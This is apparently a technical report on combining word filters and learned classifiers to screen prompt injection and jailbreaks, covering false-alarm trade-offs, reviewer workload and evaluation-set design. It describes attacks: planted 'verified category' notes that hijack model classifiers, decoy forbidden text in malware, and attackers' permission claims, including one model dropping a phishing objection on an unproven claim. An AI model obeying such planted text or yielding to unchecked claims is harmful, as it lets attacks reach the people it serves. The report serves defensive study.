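The predictions are badly off for the errors that each method is supposed to prevent, even though they look close. An operator who blocks an input when either filter flags it wants few missed attacks, but both filters miss 3.8% of attacks, nearly twice the 2.0% that the formula predicts. An operator who blocks only when both filters flag an input wants few false alarms, but gets more than three times the predicted number.

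A single correction, *c*, accounts for all of these gaps. It is the share of inputs that both filters flag, minus the share expected if the filters were independent. The share of inputs blocked is then *r*₁*r*₂ + *c* if both filters must flag an input, and 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) − *c* if either flag is enough. For CASCADE, *c* is about 1.8 percentage points among malicious texts and 1.6 among benign ones.

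The table also shows that blocking a text when either filter flags it would be a poor choice here. Compared with the pipeline alone, this raises recall by 1.4 points and the false positive rate by 3.7 points. A text that only the rule engine flags is less likely to be malicious than the average text in the collection, because the pipeline misses so few attacks that its pass is stronger evidence than the engine's flag.

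### Why filters make the same mistakes

Some attacks are harder than others for any filter. Suppose half of all attacks are openly worded and half are subtle. The rule-based filter misses 20% of the open attacks and 60% of the subtle ones, or 40% overall. The learned filter misses 2% and 18%, or 10% overall. If their errors were independent across all attacks, both filters would miss 4%. But even if the errors are independent within each half, both filters miss 0.4% of the open attacks and 10.8% of the subtle ones, or 5.6% overall.

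This explains part of the gap in CASCADE, where both filters miss 132 malicious texts instead of the expected 71. Calculating the expected number separately for each category of attack raises it only to 78, while calculating it by source and by the fixed template that surrounds many of the texts raises it to about 96. The rest must come from similarities that these labels don't capture. The pipeline also contains rules from the same project as the rule engine, so the filters may share some blind spots because the same people wrote rules for both.

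Adding a third filter and taking a majority vote may not reduce errors, because the filters can be wrong on the same inputs. Boiten calculates that if three programs are each wrong one time in ten, their majority is wrong only 28 times in 1,000, but this assumes that their errors are independent. If all three were wrong on the same inputs, the majority would still be wrong one time in ten.

### Running the rules first

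If a rule's flag is final and the classifier decides on everything else, the verdicts are the same as if both filters ran and either could block an input. Running the rules first saves computation, but probably less than developers expect. CASCADE's rule engine flags 44% of the test collection, so the slower filter could skip nearly half of those inputs. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, the engine would flag under 7%, and the slower filter would still have to process the rest. Running the rules first also hides some conflicts, because the classifier never processes the inputs that the rules flag.

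The arrangement suits rules that almost never raise false alarms. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested defences for a programming tutor whose students try to get complete solutions out of it. Thirty regular expressions, in English and Portuguese, blocked 112 of 369 attacks. Adding fixed checks on structure, length and delimiters raised this to 198, and the combination blocked none of the 111 legitimate questions. On the same inputs, Meta's Prompt Guard caught 227 attacks and raised 4 false alarms.

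An operator who blocked every input flagged by either Prompt Guard or the fixed checks would have the same 4 false alarms as with Prompt Guard alone. If the two defences' misses were independent, recall would rise from 62% to about 82%. The fixed checks raised no false alarms on the 111 questions, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The questions were also synthetic, and real students may phrase things differently.

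When rules raise false alarms, an operator who blocks an input when either filter flags it has to split the acceptable false-positive rate between the filters, since the combined rate can be as high as the sum of the two. The chatbot defence in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* handles this with two thresholds on the classifier. It blocks an input if a pattern match is confident enough or if the classifier's score exceeds the higher threshold, which its developers chose for precision. Otherwise, if the score falls between the two thresholds, it lets the input through with a warning, which can later lead it to send the model's answer to a person. The whole defence, which also checks retrieved documents and answers, had a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

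### Letting later stages overrule the rules

Inside CASCADE's pipeline, a flag from the rule module isn't final. Later stages combine the module's results with a score for similarity of meaning, and they can clear a flag or add one:

| Rule module | Pipeline's final verdict | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | 2,829 | 51 |
| flag | pass | 77 | 750 |
| pass | flag | 468 | 127 |
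| pass | pass | 105 | 593 |

The rule-based module alone would have had a recall of 83.5% and a false-positive rate of 52.7%. The later stages cleared 750 of its 801 false alarms and added 468 correct detections, so recall rose to 94.8% and the false-positive rate fell to 11.7%. If the later stages had been unable to overturn the module's flags, the false-positive rate would have been 61.0%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş conclude that the later stages mainly remove false alarms from an oversensitive set of rules.

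That conclusion depends on one template. About half of the benign texts (747) begin with the same fixed words about a tool call, and the module flagged every one. The later stages cleared 723 of these. On text outside the templates, the later stages mostly added flags, both correct and incorrect. The module flagged only 54 of the other 774 benign texts. The later stages cleared 27 of those but flagged 127 others, so false alarms rose from 54 to 154. They also roughly doubled recall on malicious texts outside the templates, from 43.6% to 86.0% in a paired comparison.

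One fixed rule in the pipeline can still override every earlier stage. CASCADE has a check for leaked secrets designed for the model's output, but in these tests the pipeline ran it on the first 100 characters of the input. If the check found a word such as "password" or a suspicious fragment of code, the pipeline blocked the text even though the earlier stages had allowed it. This happened 27 times, and 23 of the blocked texts were benign, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

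### Referring conflicts to a person or a slower model

An operator can refer conflicting verdicts to reviewers instead of choosing between the two filters. If the CASCADE rule engine and pipeline were separate filters, referring every conflict would send reviewers 1,473 of the 5,000 texts. If the reviewers made no mistakes, recall would be 96.2%, as high as when either filter can block a text alone, and the false-positive rate would be 2.3%, as low as when both must flag it. The 132 attacks that both filters passed would still get through unreviewed.

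The main difficulty with sending disagreements to reviewers is the workload. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and the filters disagree on attacks and on harmless inputs as often as they do in the test collection, reviewers would receive about 1,340 inputs, about 37 of them attacks. Reviewers who find one attack in every 36 cases may start approving everything.

CASCADE refers texts for review mostly because of their scores, but it also refers a text when the intent assigned by the rule module conflicts with the signals from the comparison of meanings. Without a review model, the pipeline denies only 51 texts and refers 3,424, or 68.5% of the collection, which is a larger share of traffic than most operators could afford to have people read.

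Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore tested a local language model, Llama 3, as a first reviewer:

| | Without review model | With review model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts left for a person | 3,424 (68.5%) | 1,932 (38.6%) |
| Texts denied | 51 | 1,543 |
| Benign texts denied | 23 (1.5%) | 72 (4.7%) |
| Average time per text | 12 ms | 834 ms |
| Texts processed per second | 83.6 | 1.2 |

The pipeline called the model on 1,628 texts, 32.6% of the total, and each call took about 2.5 seconds. The model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, of which 1,443 were correct. This usefully reduced human work, but it took about 68 minutes of computing and tripled the number of benign texts denied without human involvement. The pipeline never sent the model the texts it had referred because of conflicting signals, so the test doesn't measure how well a language model settles conflicts.

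The review model could only make the outcome stricter. It classified 90 of the referred texts as harmless, but a condition in the pipeline prevented it from releasing any of them. Releasing them would have removed 57 false alarms and let 33 more attacks through. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

The model's verdicts were also inconsistent. The pipeline sent it 360 groups of identical texts, and the verdicts differed within 23 of them, even though the developers had used the model's least random setting. Adding this kind of referral therefore gives up the consistency of a rule-based filter.

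MCP-Guard, a similar three-stage system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discuss, calls its language model only when a trained detector's score falls in a narrow ambiguous range. Its developers state that over 90% of traffic skips the language model, but they give no measured rate. CASCADE's measured share was 67%, which is a good reason to measure MCP-Guard's too.

### Turning rules into features

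A rule match can also serve as evidence instead of a verdict. The clearest precedent comes from web security. ModSecurity, an open-source firewall for web applications, checks each request against a public collection of rules. Each rule has a severity from 2 to 5, and the firewall adds up the severities of the rules that match. With *x*ᵢ equal to 1 if rule *i* matches and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ for its severity and *θ* for the threshold, the condition is:

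block if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *θ*; otherwise pass.

People choose these severities by judging how dangerous each type of attack is. But a rule for a dangerous attack can also match a lot of harmless traffic, and a high severity then causes false alarms. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules but set their weights with a model trained on examples. It used 40,000 database queries for training and 10,000 for testing, half of them harmless and half SQL injections, which are attacks that insert database commands through a form field.

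ModSecurity has four levels of strictness, and each level adds rules to the one below. The table shows the share of attacks detected at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Level (SQL injection rules enabled) | Fixed severities | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the default (20) | 92.50% | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 (51) | 75.45% | 99.34% | 99.41% |
| 3 (58) | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |
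| 4 (60) | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |

With fixed severities, adding rules makes the firewall worse. The new rules also match harmless queries, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and more attacks fall below it. The same rules help when their weights are learned. Logistic regression uses the same weighted sum as ModSecurity, but it can give a rule a weight near zero, or even a negative weight if the rule matches mostly harmless queries. One version gave 18 rules a weight of zero with no loss of detection.

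Scano and colleagues report an improvement of over 45%, based on detection rates of 99.45% versus 68.55% at the strictest level. That is a relative increase, equal to about 31 percentage points. An operator could also use the default level, which detects 92.50% of attacks without any training. Compared with that baseline, the gain is about 7 percentage points, though it still cuts missed attacks from 7.5% to about 0.6%.

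Learned weights made no difference at the default level. A model that receives only the list of matching rules must give two queries the same score if they match the same rules, even if one is an attack. A prompt filter would have the same limitation unless its model also received the text. The 2024 test also favoured learning, because its training and test queries came from the same pool. Prompts vary more than database queries, so the gain may not be the same size for a prompt filter.

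Using rules as features has another drawback. An operator who writes a rule to stop a newly discovered attack can no longer count on a match to block it, because the trained model may give the rule little weight. Operators could avoid this by letting a few precise rules block inputs outright and using the rest as features.

### Consulting rules only when the classifier is uncertain

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested a narrower use of rules on prompts. Its classifier converts a prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and scores the vector with logistic regression. Prompts with high scores are treated as harmful and those with low scores as harmless. The system adds hand-written rules only for prompts whose scores fall in the uncertain range between.

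The rules detect signs of an attempt to change who gives the instructions. An attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, imitating a system message adds 3.1, and a request to encode or disguise text adds 2.8. Some combinations add extra points, so a prompt that contains both an override and a request for encoding gets 3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4 points. Other rules subtract points, for example when a prompt mentions research or a class and contains no sign of an override, evasion or harm.

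Akinrele and Gowda measured the effect with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful inputs and the F1 for harmless ones, and with recall at a fixed false-positive rate:

| Test set | Macro-F1, classifier alone | Macro-F1, with rules | Recall at 1% false positives, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.830 | 0.843 | 50.8% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.717 | 0.726 | 18.7% |
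| Injections and NotInject prompts | 0.615 | 0.645 | 1.4% |
| Qualifire, a larger injection benchmark | 0.715 | 0.730 | 6.3% |

Adding the rules raised macro-F1 slightly on every set but didn't change recall at 1%, 5% or 10% false positives. The rules apparently changed some verdicts near the threshold without changing how the system ranks prompts from least to most suspicious. The increases in macro-F1 are no larger than the variation between the three random splits of the training data, which contained only 694 prompts. This is weak evidence that the rules help, and an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would see no improvement in recall.

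Sending uncertain prompts to a separate model built on word counts and the rules gave worse results. On Qualifire, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6%.

Akinrele and Gowda had more success when they used the rules as features in a small logistic regression, together with the score of a stronger classifier, RoBERTa. Recall at 1% false positives rose from 11.1% to 27.9% on the injections and NotInject prompts, and from 10.0% to 11.8% on Qualifire. The first gain is large, but RoBERTa's own result varied widely between splits, and at 10% false positives the combination did slightly worse than RoBERTa alone. Another classifier, DeBERTa, reached 35.2% on the same prompts without any rules. Choosing a better classifier may therefore help more than adding rules to a weaker one.

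### Word filters and classifiers in products

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets an operator combine rule-based and learned filters in one guardrail. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, an operator can list words and phrases to block on an exact match, such as profanity or competitors' names. The operator can also add content filters for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, and adjust the strength of each.

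AWS's page gives no rule for settling a conflict between these filters. It presents each as able to block content by itself, which suggests that a flag from either is enough to block a prompt. In that case, lowering the strength of a content filter wouldn't let through a harmless prompt that contains a listed word, and the operator would have to edit the list.

AWS's sensitive-information filter can mask private data instead of blocking the text that contains it. The filter combines a trained model with regular expressions that the operator can add. If a regular expression matches a made-up access key, the user loses only a few characters to masking instead of the whole answer. Masking suits conflicts over a specific piece of text, but not conflicts over what the user is requesting.

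Some developers combine the two kinds of filter on a model's output instead. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a module that uses symbolic filters and trained classifiers to detect factual, ethical and safety problems in answers. Such a module can catch harmful answers to prompts that both input filters passed.

### Adding more filters until one catches the attack

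If two filters miss some attacks, an operator could add more filters and block an input whenever any of them flags it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters against ten published jailbreak techniques. They found that nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, and concluded that earlier studies, which attacked models with no filter in place, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

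The false alarms make this much less encouraging. Xin and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics and measured each filter without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta's first version) | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a judge | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
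| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

Prompt Guard flagged every prompt, so it would count as detecting any technique. If all six filters were used and a flag from any one blocked a prompt, every harmless prompt in the test would be blocked. Without Prompt Guard, the combined false-positive rate would be between 14%, if o3 flags every harmless prompt that the others flag, and 43%, if no two filters flag the same harmless prompt. If the filters' false positives were independent, the rate would be about 37%.

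These harmless prompts are unusually difficult (one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved), so everyday traffic would produce fewer false alarms. All six filters are learned, so the test doesn't measure what a word list would add.

A single good filter may be a better choice than the whole set. The o3 model detected most of the jailbreaks by itself, but it took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per prompt. Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds and had fewer than half as many false alarms, but it missed more jailbreaks. Maiorano found a similar trade-off in the programming tutor, where NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught all 369 attacks but blocked 18 of the 111 legitimate questions and took about 1.5 seconds per question.

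## Why attackers look for inputs on which the filters conflict

Recall and the false-positive rate are averages over a test set, so they predict how a filter will perform on inputs drawn from the same mixture, but an attacker doesn't have to draw from it. An attacker who wants an answer to one harmful request can try many wordings and keep whichever gets through. Wordings that only one of two filters flags are usually easier to find than wordings that neither flags. How useful these conflicting cases are to the attacker depends on how the application combines the filters' verdicts.

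### What a conflict is worth under each rule

Suppose an attacker can word the same harmful request in 100 ways. As in the earlier invented example, the rule-based filter flags 60% of them, the learned filter flags 90%, and their errors are independent. Both filters then flag 54 wordings, only the rule-based filter flags 6, only the learned filter flags 36, and neither flags the last 4. The filters conflict on 42 wordings:

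| How the application combines the verdicts | What a conflict gives the attacker | Wordings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only if both filters flag | passage | 46 |
| Runs the classifier only on what the rules flag | passage, usually without the classifier running | 46 |
| Blocks if either filter flags | one filter fewer to get past | 4 |
| Refers conflicts to a person | a chance that the reviewer approves | 4, plus any that reviewers approve |

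In the second arrangement, screening ends when a rule passes an input. This saves computation, but the classifier never processes the 36 wordings that only it would have flagged.

If the application blocks every request that either filter flags, its recall is 96%. An attacker who tries wordings at random then has an even chance of success within 17 attempts, and can reuse a successful wording as often as they like. If the application blocks only requests that both filters flag, the attacker has a 95% chance of success within five attempts.

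A conflict helps the attacker even when the application blocks the input. The classifier passes 4 of the 40 wordings that the rules pass. An attacker who knows how to avoid the rules therefore succeeds once in 10 attempts instead of once in 25, and needs only 7 attempts for an even chance of success.

Real wordings aren't independent draws, so these numbers are only illustrative. A small change to a wording that almost passed is more likely to work than a fresh attempt, which favours the attacker. But some rewording stops the request from working on the model, and failed attempts leave a record. Munirathinam's technique uses that record to lower the threshold for a source with many near misses. The technique doesn't help against an attacker who tests wordings on a private copy of the filter, and both Munirathinam's expressions and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are free to download.

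If the application refers conflicts to reviewers, an attacker can also take up the reviewers' time with harmless inputs on which the filters conflict. In the earlier example based on CASCADE's disagreement rates, reviewers received about 1,340 inputs, of which one in 36 was an attack. An attacker who added 1,000 such harmless inputs would lower that share to one in 63. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions a related possibility, that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human approval.

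### What verdicts reveal

The sender learns something about the filter from every verdict. Word lists are especially easy to reconstruct, because a listed word always gets the same result.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended their chats with an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt. An Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, which probably fired because the model repeated the name in its reply. The names caused no errors through OpenAI's API, which suggests that the filter was part of the chat product, not the model. Outsiders had learned some of the list's entries and roughly where the filter ran by typing names. They could learn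 the entries of a word list on inputs in the same way.

Using two filters can reveal more to an attacker than using one if the application shows which filter blocked the text. For example, the refusal in NVIDIA's tutorial includes the kind of rule the output triggered. An attacker who receives such a message knows which filter to try to evade next. Showing the same message for every block reveals less, but it leaves honest users without an explanation. Response time may also reveal which filter blocked the text, since rules run much faster than a classifier.

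Defenders can learn from refusals too. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders look for issues to act on by noting what triggers the guardrails that keep a model from helping attackers. If a model refuses to continue with a piece of code, for instance, the code may contain an exploitable weakness. The refusal could also be a false alarm, as with the trigger words discussed earlier, so defenders still have to check the code. An attacker with access to the same model and code can learn the same thing from a refusal.

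### Blocking as denial of service

Some attackers want a filter to block harmless inputs. If they can get text that triggers the filter into somebody else's request, the application refuses to serve that person. The article in the AI Incident Database reports, for example, that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in barely legible print inside an image of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped responding when a user submitted the image, and the user might not have known why.

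Learned filters have the same weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, generated seemingly safe texts of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' requests. Their attacker needed access to the filter's weights and a way to alter the template that a user's software wraps around each prompt, so the attack is harder than sending someone an image. The result may not hold for newer filters, since Llama Guard 3 is from 2024.

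Blocking every input that either filter flags stops more attacks that aim to get through, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to deny service to other users, because harmless text that triggers only one filter is enough. If the operator blocks only inputs that both filters flag, the attacker has to find text that triggers both.

Malware authors have begun to use this kind of denial against defenders' own tools. ESET found a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script, and was apparently meant to make a language model refuse to read on before it reached the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware with a similar comment about nuclear and biological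 weapons.

Both reports are evidence of what the attackers intended, but neither measures how often the trick works. The malware gets through if the scanner passes a file when the model refuses to answer. If the scanner flags the file instead, the comment leads to the malware being detected. A search for known malicious code would continue past the comment in either case.

A filter that takes too long can cause the same problem as one that refuses. According to *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted text can make a language model used as a guardrail take up to 148 times as long, and some systems let requests through when the guardrail runs out of time or computing power.

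### Text that influences the filter judging it

If a regular expression matches part of an input, a sentence elsewhere in the input that says the text is harmless cannot undo the match. A language model used as a filter also processes that sentence, and may treat it as evidence or even as an instruction.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, measured how far such text can change a classifier's answer. They asked five systems to sort news articles into four topics. Three were general language models (GPT-6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash), and two, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, were built only to choose among given options. For each article, they picked a wrong topic at random and added a short note that presented it as the verified category. A second version of the note included an extra sentence calling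 the label certain. They excluded articles that already got the attacker's topic without the note, and counted the others as hijacked if the system returned that topic when the note was present.

The study also tested a common safeguard, which sends an answer to a person if the classifier seems unsure. With *p* for the probability of the chosen label and *τ* for the cut-off, the condition is:

raise an alarm if 1 − *p* > *τ*; otherwise accept the label.

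Yao and colleagues set *τ* on articles without planted text, so that about 5% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm. These are the results from their larger test, with 500 articles to set the cut-off and 400 others to measure the outcome:

| System | Hijacked by plain note | Of these, no alarm | Hijacked by note claiming certainty | Of these, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
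| Kimi K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

One extra sentence made the attack succeed on every article for the three language models and prevented nearly all the alarms. The attacker did not need to query the models or know the cut-off. On a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the safeguard missed 98–100% of the cases in which the same kind of note hijacked the language models.

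The safeguard had scored well on a standard measure. Across fifteen kinds of planted text that lacked the claim of certainty, a randomly chosen hijacked answer was less confident than a randomly chosen ordinary one 92–93% of the time. But most ordinary answers are almost certain, so a cut-off that flags only 5% of them has to be low. In a smaller test, the cut-off for the language models was a top probability between 0.62 and 0.72. The safeguard therefore did not flag a sports article filed as world news with a probability of 0.73, although that probability was unusually low.

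Asking another language model for a second opinion didn't help. Whichever two of the three models were paired, the second gave the attacker's label on 99–100% of the articles on which the certainty note had hijacked the first. Two similar learned filters may therefore both be wrong on an input where an operator hopes they will conflict. Jev 1.14 was a better check, because it repeated the attacker's label on only 10–12% of those articles.

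A brief warning to ignore instructions in the article lowered the plain note's success rate on the language models by 13 to 22 percentage points, but the certainty note still hijacked 99–100% of articles. The same warning protected Microsoft-Decision-1 completely against both notes. Stricter rules, which put markers around the article and stated that everything between them was data, worked better. When these rules were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, the certainty note hijacked only 1–3% of articles. When they came after the question, it hijacked 33% of articles on GPT-6 Luna. A text written by someone who knew the markers raised that to 89%, but succeeded on only 4% of articles when the rules were in the system message.

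An attacker who could query the systems did better against the two decision models. Yao and colleagues searched automatically through combinations of handwritten phrases, scoring at most 50 texts per system. The best text hijacked 95% of test articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% on Jev 1.14, which the fixed notes had hijacked at most 16% of the time. Jev 1.14's low rate on fixed notes poorly predicted its resistance to texts chosen by search.

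None of the five systems was working as a safety filter, and the study didn't test dedicated safety classifiers, so its rates don't directly apply to safety filters. The mechanism is still relevant to guard models such as Shieldstral, which also answer a question about a text by giving each option a probability. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by the security company HiddenLayer in which planted text pushed a language-model guardrail's confidence below its flagging threshold. They also cite a study of guardrail models by Azizi and colleagues, in which sending the least certain 10% of traffic to reviewers only lowered the share of attacks that got through from 60% to 54%.

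Attackers can also influence some rule-based filters by adding certain words. CASCADE's rule engine gives less weight to weak signals when a text contains "explain" or "debug", and Akinrele and Gowda's rules subtract points for mentions of research. Such words have only the effect written into the rules. A plain pattern search with no exceptions doesn't have this weakness.

This matters when a learned filter can overrule a rule. CASCADE's review model can only make a verdict stricter, so no planted sentence can cause it to let an attack through.

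### What attackers have done so far

Attackers write text for the learned filters and models that will judge it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from four families that contain messages to AI analysis tools. The earliest family has a two-line comment stating that the script is harmless and needs no analysis, and the same comment later appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, far less often than the certainty note did in Yao and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that malicious code is strong evidence against a claim that it is harmless.

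Fetterman points out that such a message has to be in plain text to work, so it is always detectable. That is true of a copied comment, which a single regular expression would find in all ten scripts. A reworded comment would be just as visible, but a rule would miss it unless somebody had anticipated the new wording. Either type of filter can therefore catch a message of this kind that the other misses.

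The broadest evidence on what attackers type comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Talos collected prompt logs that attackers had left behind while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found no sophisticated encoding. Attackers most often claimed to own the system they wanted to attack, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report flaws). Some split a project into harmless-looking pieces, or saved a statement of permission in the model's memory so that it applied to every later session. According to a repost of the Google Cloud blog, attackers have similarly asked Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor.

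In one of Talos's cases, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send "account update" messages to people on lists from other companies. The model objected that this was close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of the site, and the model dropped its objection. It even suggested an innocent explanation for the names of the lists.

These findings make elaborate disguises look like a less urgent problem. Attackers who succeed by claiming permission have no reason to search for a harder method, and nothing in the logs suggests that they were looking for inputs on which two filters disagree. But Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected or how often each tactic failed, and attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than the rest. The logs also record refusals by the models themselves, and attackers might need to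 try harder against an application with separate filters in front of its model.

Plain language can make filters disagree without any disguise. The developers of Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit that Talos examined, wrote its instructions with neutral verbs instead of hostile ones. This defeats a list of trigger words, though a learned filter could in principle recognise the task from its context. However, Talos found little or no sign of refusals, so the models usually missed it too. The toolkit also divided its campaigns among more than a dozen agents, and a request for one small, ordinary-looking step will often get past both kinds of filter. Talos's evidence therefore points at least as much to double faults, where both filters miss an attack, as to conflicts.

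Claims of permission are more likely to cause a conflict. Consider a request such as:

> This is my own server, so please check it for weak passwords.

A word list that includes "passwords" would flag the request, whoever sent it. A learned filter might pass it because of the claim in the first half. The rule is right only if the claim is false, but the text is the same either way, so neither filter can determine from the text whether the claim is true. In some of the logs, the model responded with a request for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement before continuing. An application that could check such a document would have better evidence for its decision than either filter has.

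## How to build an evaluation set from conflicting verdicts

An operator who runs two filters can look for the inputs on which they conflict before an attacker does. These inputs are a small part of ordinary traffic, so a plain random sample contains few of them. A set made only of conflicts has a different fault, because it leaves out every mistake that both filters make. The procedure below collects many conflicts and still lets the operator estimate error rates for the whole traffic:

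1. Write down the policy before looking at any verdict.
2. Fix the version, settings and threshold of each filter.
3. Gather candidate texts.
4. Run both filters on every candidate and record both verdicts.
5. Sort the candidates into the four joint outcomes.
6. Draw a random sample from each outcome, taking a larger share of the conflicts, and record each text's chance of selection.
7. Have people label the sampled texts without seeing the verdicts.
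8. Put each text and all its variants in the same split, either training or test.
9. Weight each labelled text by the inverse of its chance of selection when estimating error rates.

### Policy, versions and thresholds

A harmless policy is enough to show how the steps work. Suppose a school kitchen has a recipe assistant, and its policy is to flag any request for a recipe that contains nuts. The rule-based filter flags every text that contains the letters "nut". The learned filter is a classifier whose training examples included marzipan but not frangipane, both of which contain almonds. Its verdicts here are invented:

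| Request | Correct verdict | Rule-based filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a recipe for walnut cake. | flag | flag | flag |
| Share a recipe for carrot cake without walnuts. | pass | flag | pass |
| How do I make marzipan? | flag | pass | flag |
| How do I make frangipane? | flag | pass | pass |

The policy has to settle borderline cases before anyone sees the verdicts. Peanuts are legumes and coconuts are not botanical nuts, but a school may want to exclude either. Someone who has already seen the classifier pass coconut may be tempted to write a policy that permits it, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

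Thresholds should also be fixed early, because changing one moves texts from one joint outcome to another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around a language model. They set each adjustable threshold so that the safeguard blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. None of these instructions appeared in the test, since choosing thresholds on the test texts would have inflated the results. The 1% rate did not hold on other collections of harmless text, so an operator should expect a different false-positive rate on real traffic and measure it there.

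### Gathering candidates and running both filters

Real requests are best for estimating error rates because the operator knows how many there were and can sample them at random. Texts written to probe a weakness are also useful, but their results belong in a separate table because the texts are not drawn from the traffic and so have no sampling weight.

Both filters must process every candidate, even if the live application stops as soon as a rule flags something. They must also process the same text. If the classifier receives only the first 512 tokens of a document and the rules search all of it, the record should include that difference, since a conflict may result from the missing text rather than the wording.

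Attack tests often don't compare safeguards on the same prompts. A tester typically searches for a prompt that gets past one safeguard, searches again for a prompt that gets past another, and compares the lists of harmful requests that succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this comparison shows which requests an attacker can get past each safeguard when free to choose the wording, but not whether both safeguards fail on the same prompt. They admit that an earlier version of their work confused these two results.

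### Sampling and labelling

For the hand-labelled part of their Common Crawl audit, Stranisci and colleagues grouped sentences by which of the seven systems had flagged them, then drew 500 with extra weight on the disagreements. Two filters can produce four patterns of verdicts, but seven can produce 128, so 500 sentences spread evenly would give only about four per pattern. With many filters, it is therefore better to group the patterns, for example by how many filters of each kind flagged the text.

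The two students who labelled the documents answered three questions about each one: whether they would remove it, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. Asking about both harms helps, because a labeller who looks only for danger will tend to find it. The written answers also show why people disagree. The students recommended removing some advertisements for sexual services as degrading, but keeping similar ones so that sex workers remained visible. For an input filter, the first question should be whether the text breaches the written policy, because "Would you remove this?" invites labellers to apply a policy of their own.

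Labellers should not see the filters' verdicts, since a flag makes a text look suspicious. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, followed this rule when three people labelled 219 agent responses to planted instructions. A committee of language models had already judged the responses, but its members could have agreed because they shared a bias. The committee's agreement with the human consensus had a kappa of 0.918, compared with 0.851 between the people themselves. Another automatic judge missed 24 of the 60 cases in which people found that the agent had complied, so an operator who used it instead of people would have had wrong labels for two fifths of the successful attacks.

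Some texts have no clear correct label. Liu and colleagues reviewed 50 agent skills that their classifier was uncertain about and found 22 vulnerable and 19 not vulnerable, while experts disagreed about the other 9. Such cases can be given a third label, "unclear", so that they are not arbitrarily counted as errors by one filter or the other. The operator can then calculate the error rates twice, counting the unclear texts first as harmful and then as harmless.

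### Keeping variants together

Test sets often contain several versions of the same text. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test set, a classifier can get the second right by having learned the first. Splitting the original texts before creating the variants prevents this. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) started with 60 questions for each of six types of application and assigned 30 to training, 15 to validation and 15 to testing before having GPT-4o expand each group to 100. In the kitchen example, the requests for carrot cake with and without walnuts belong in the same split.

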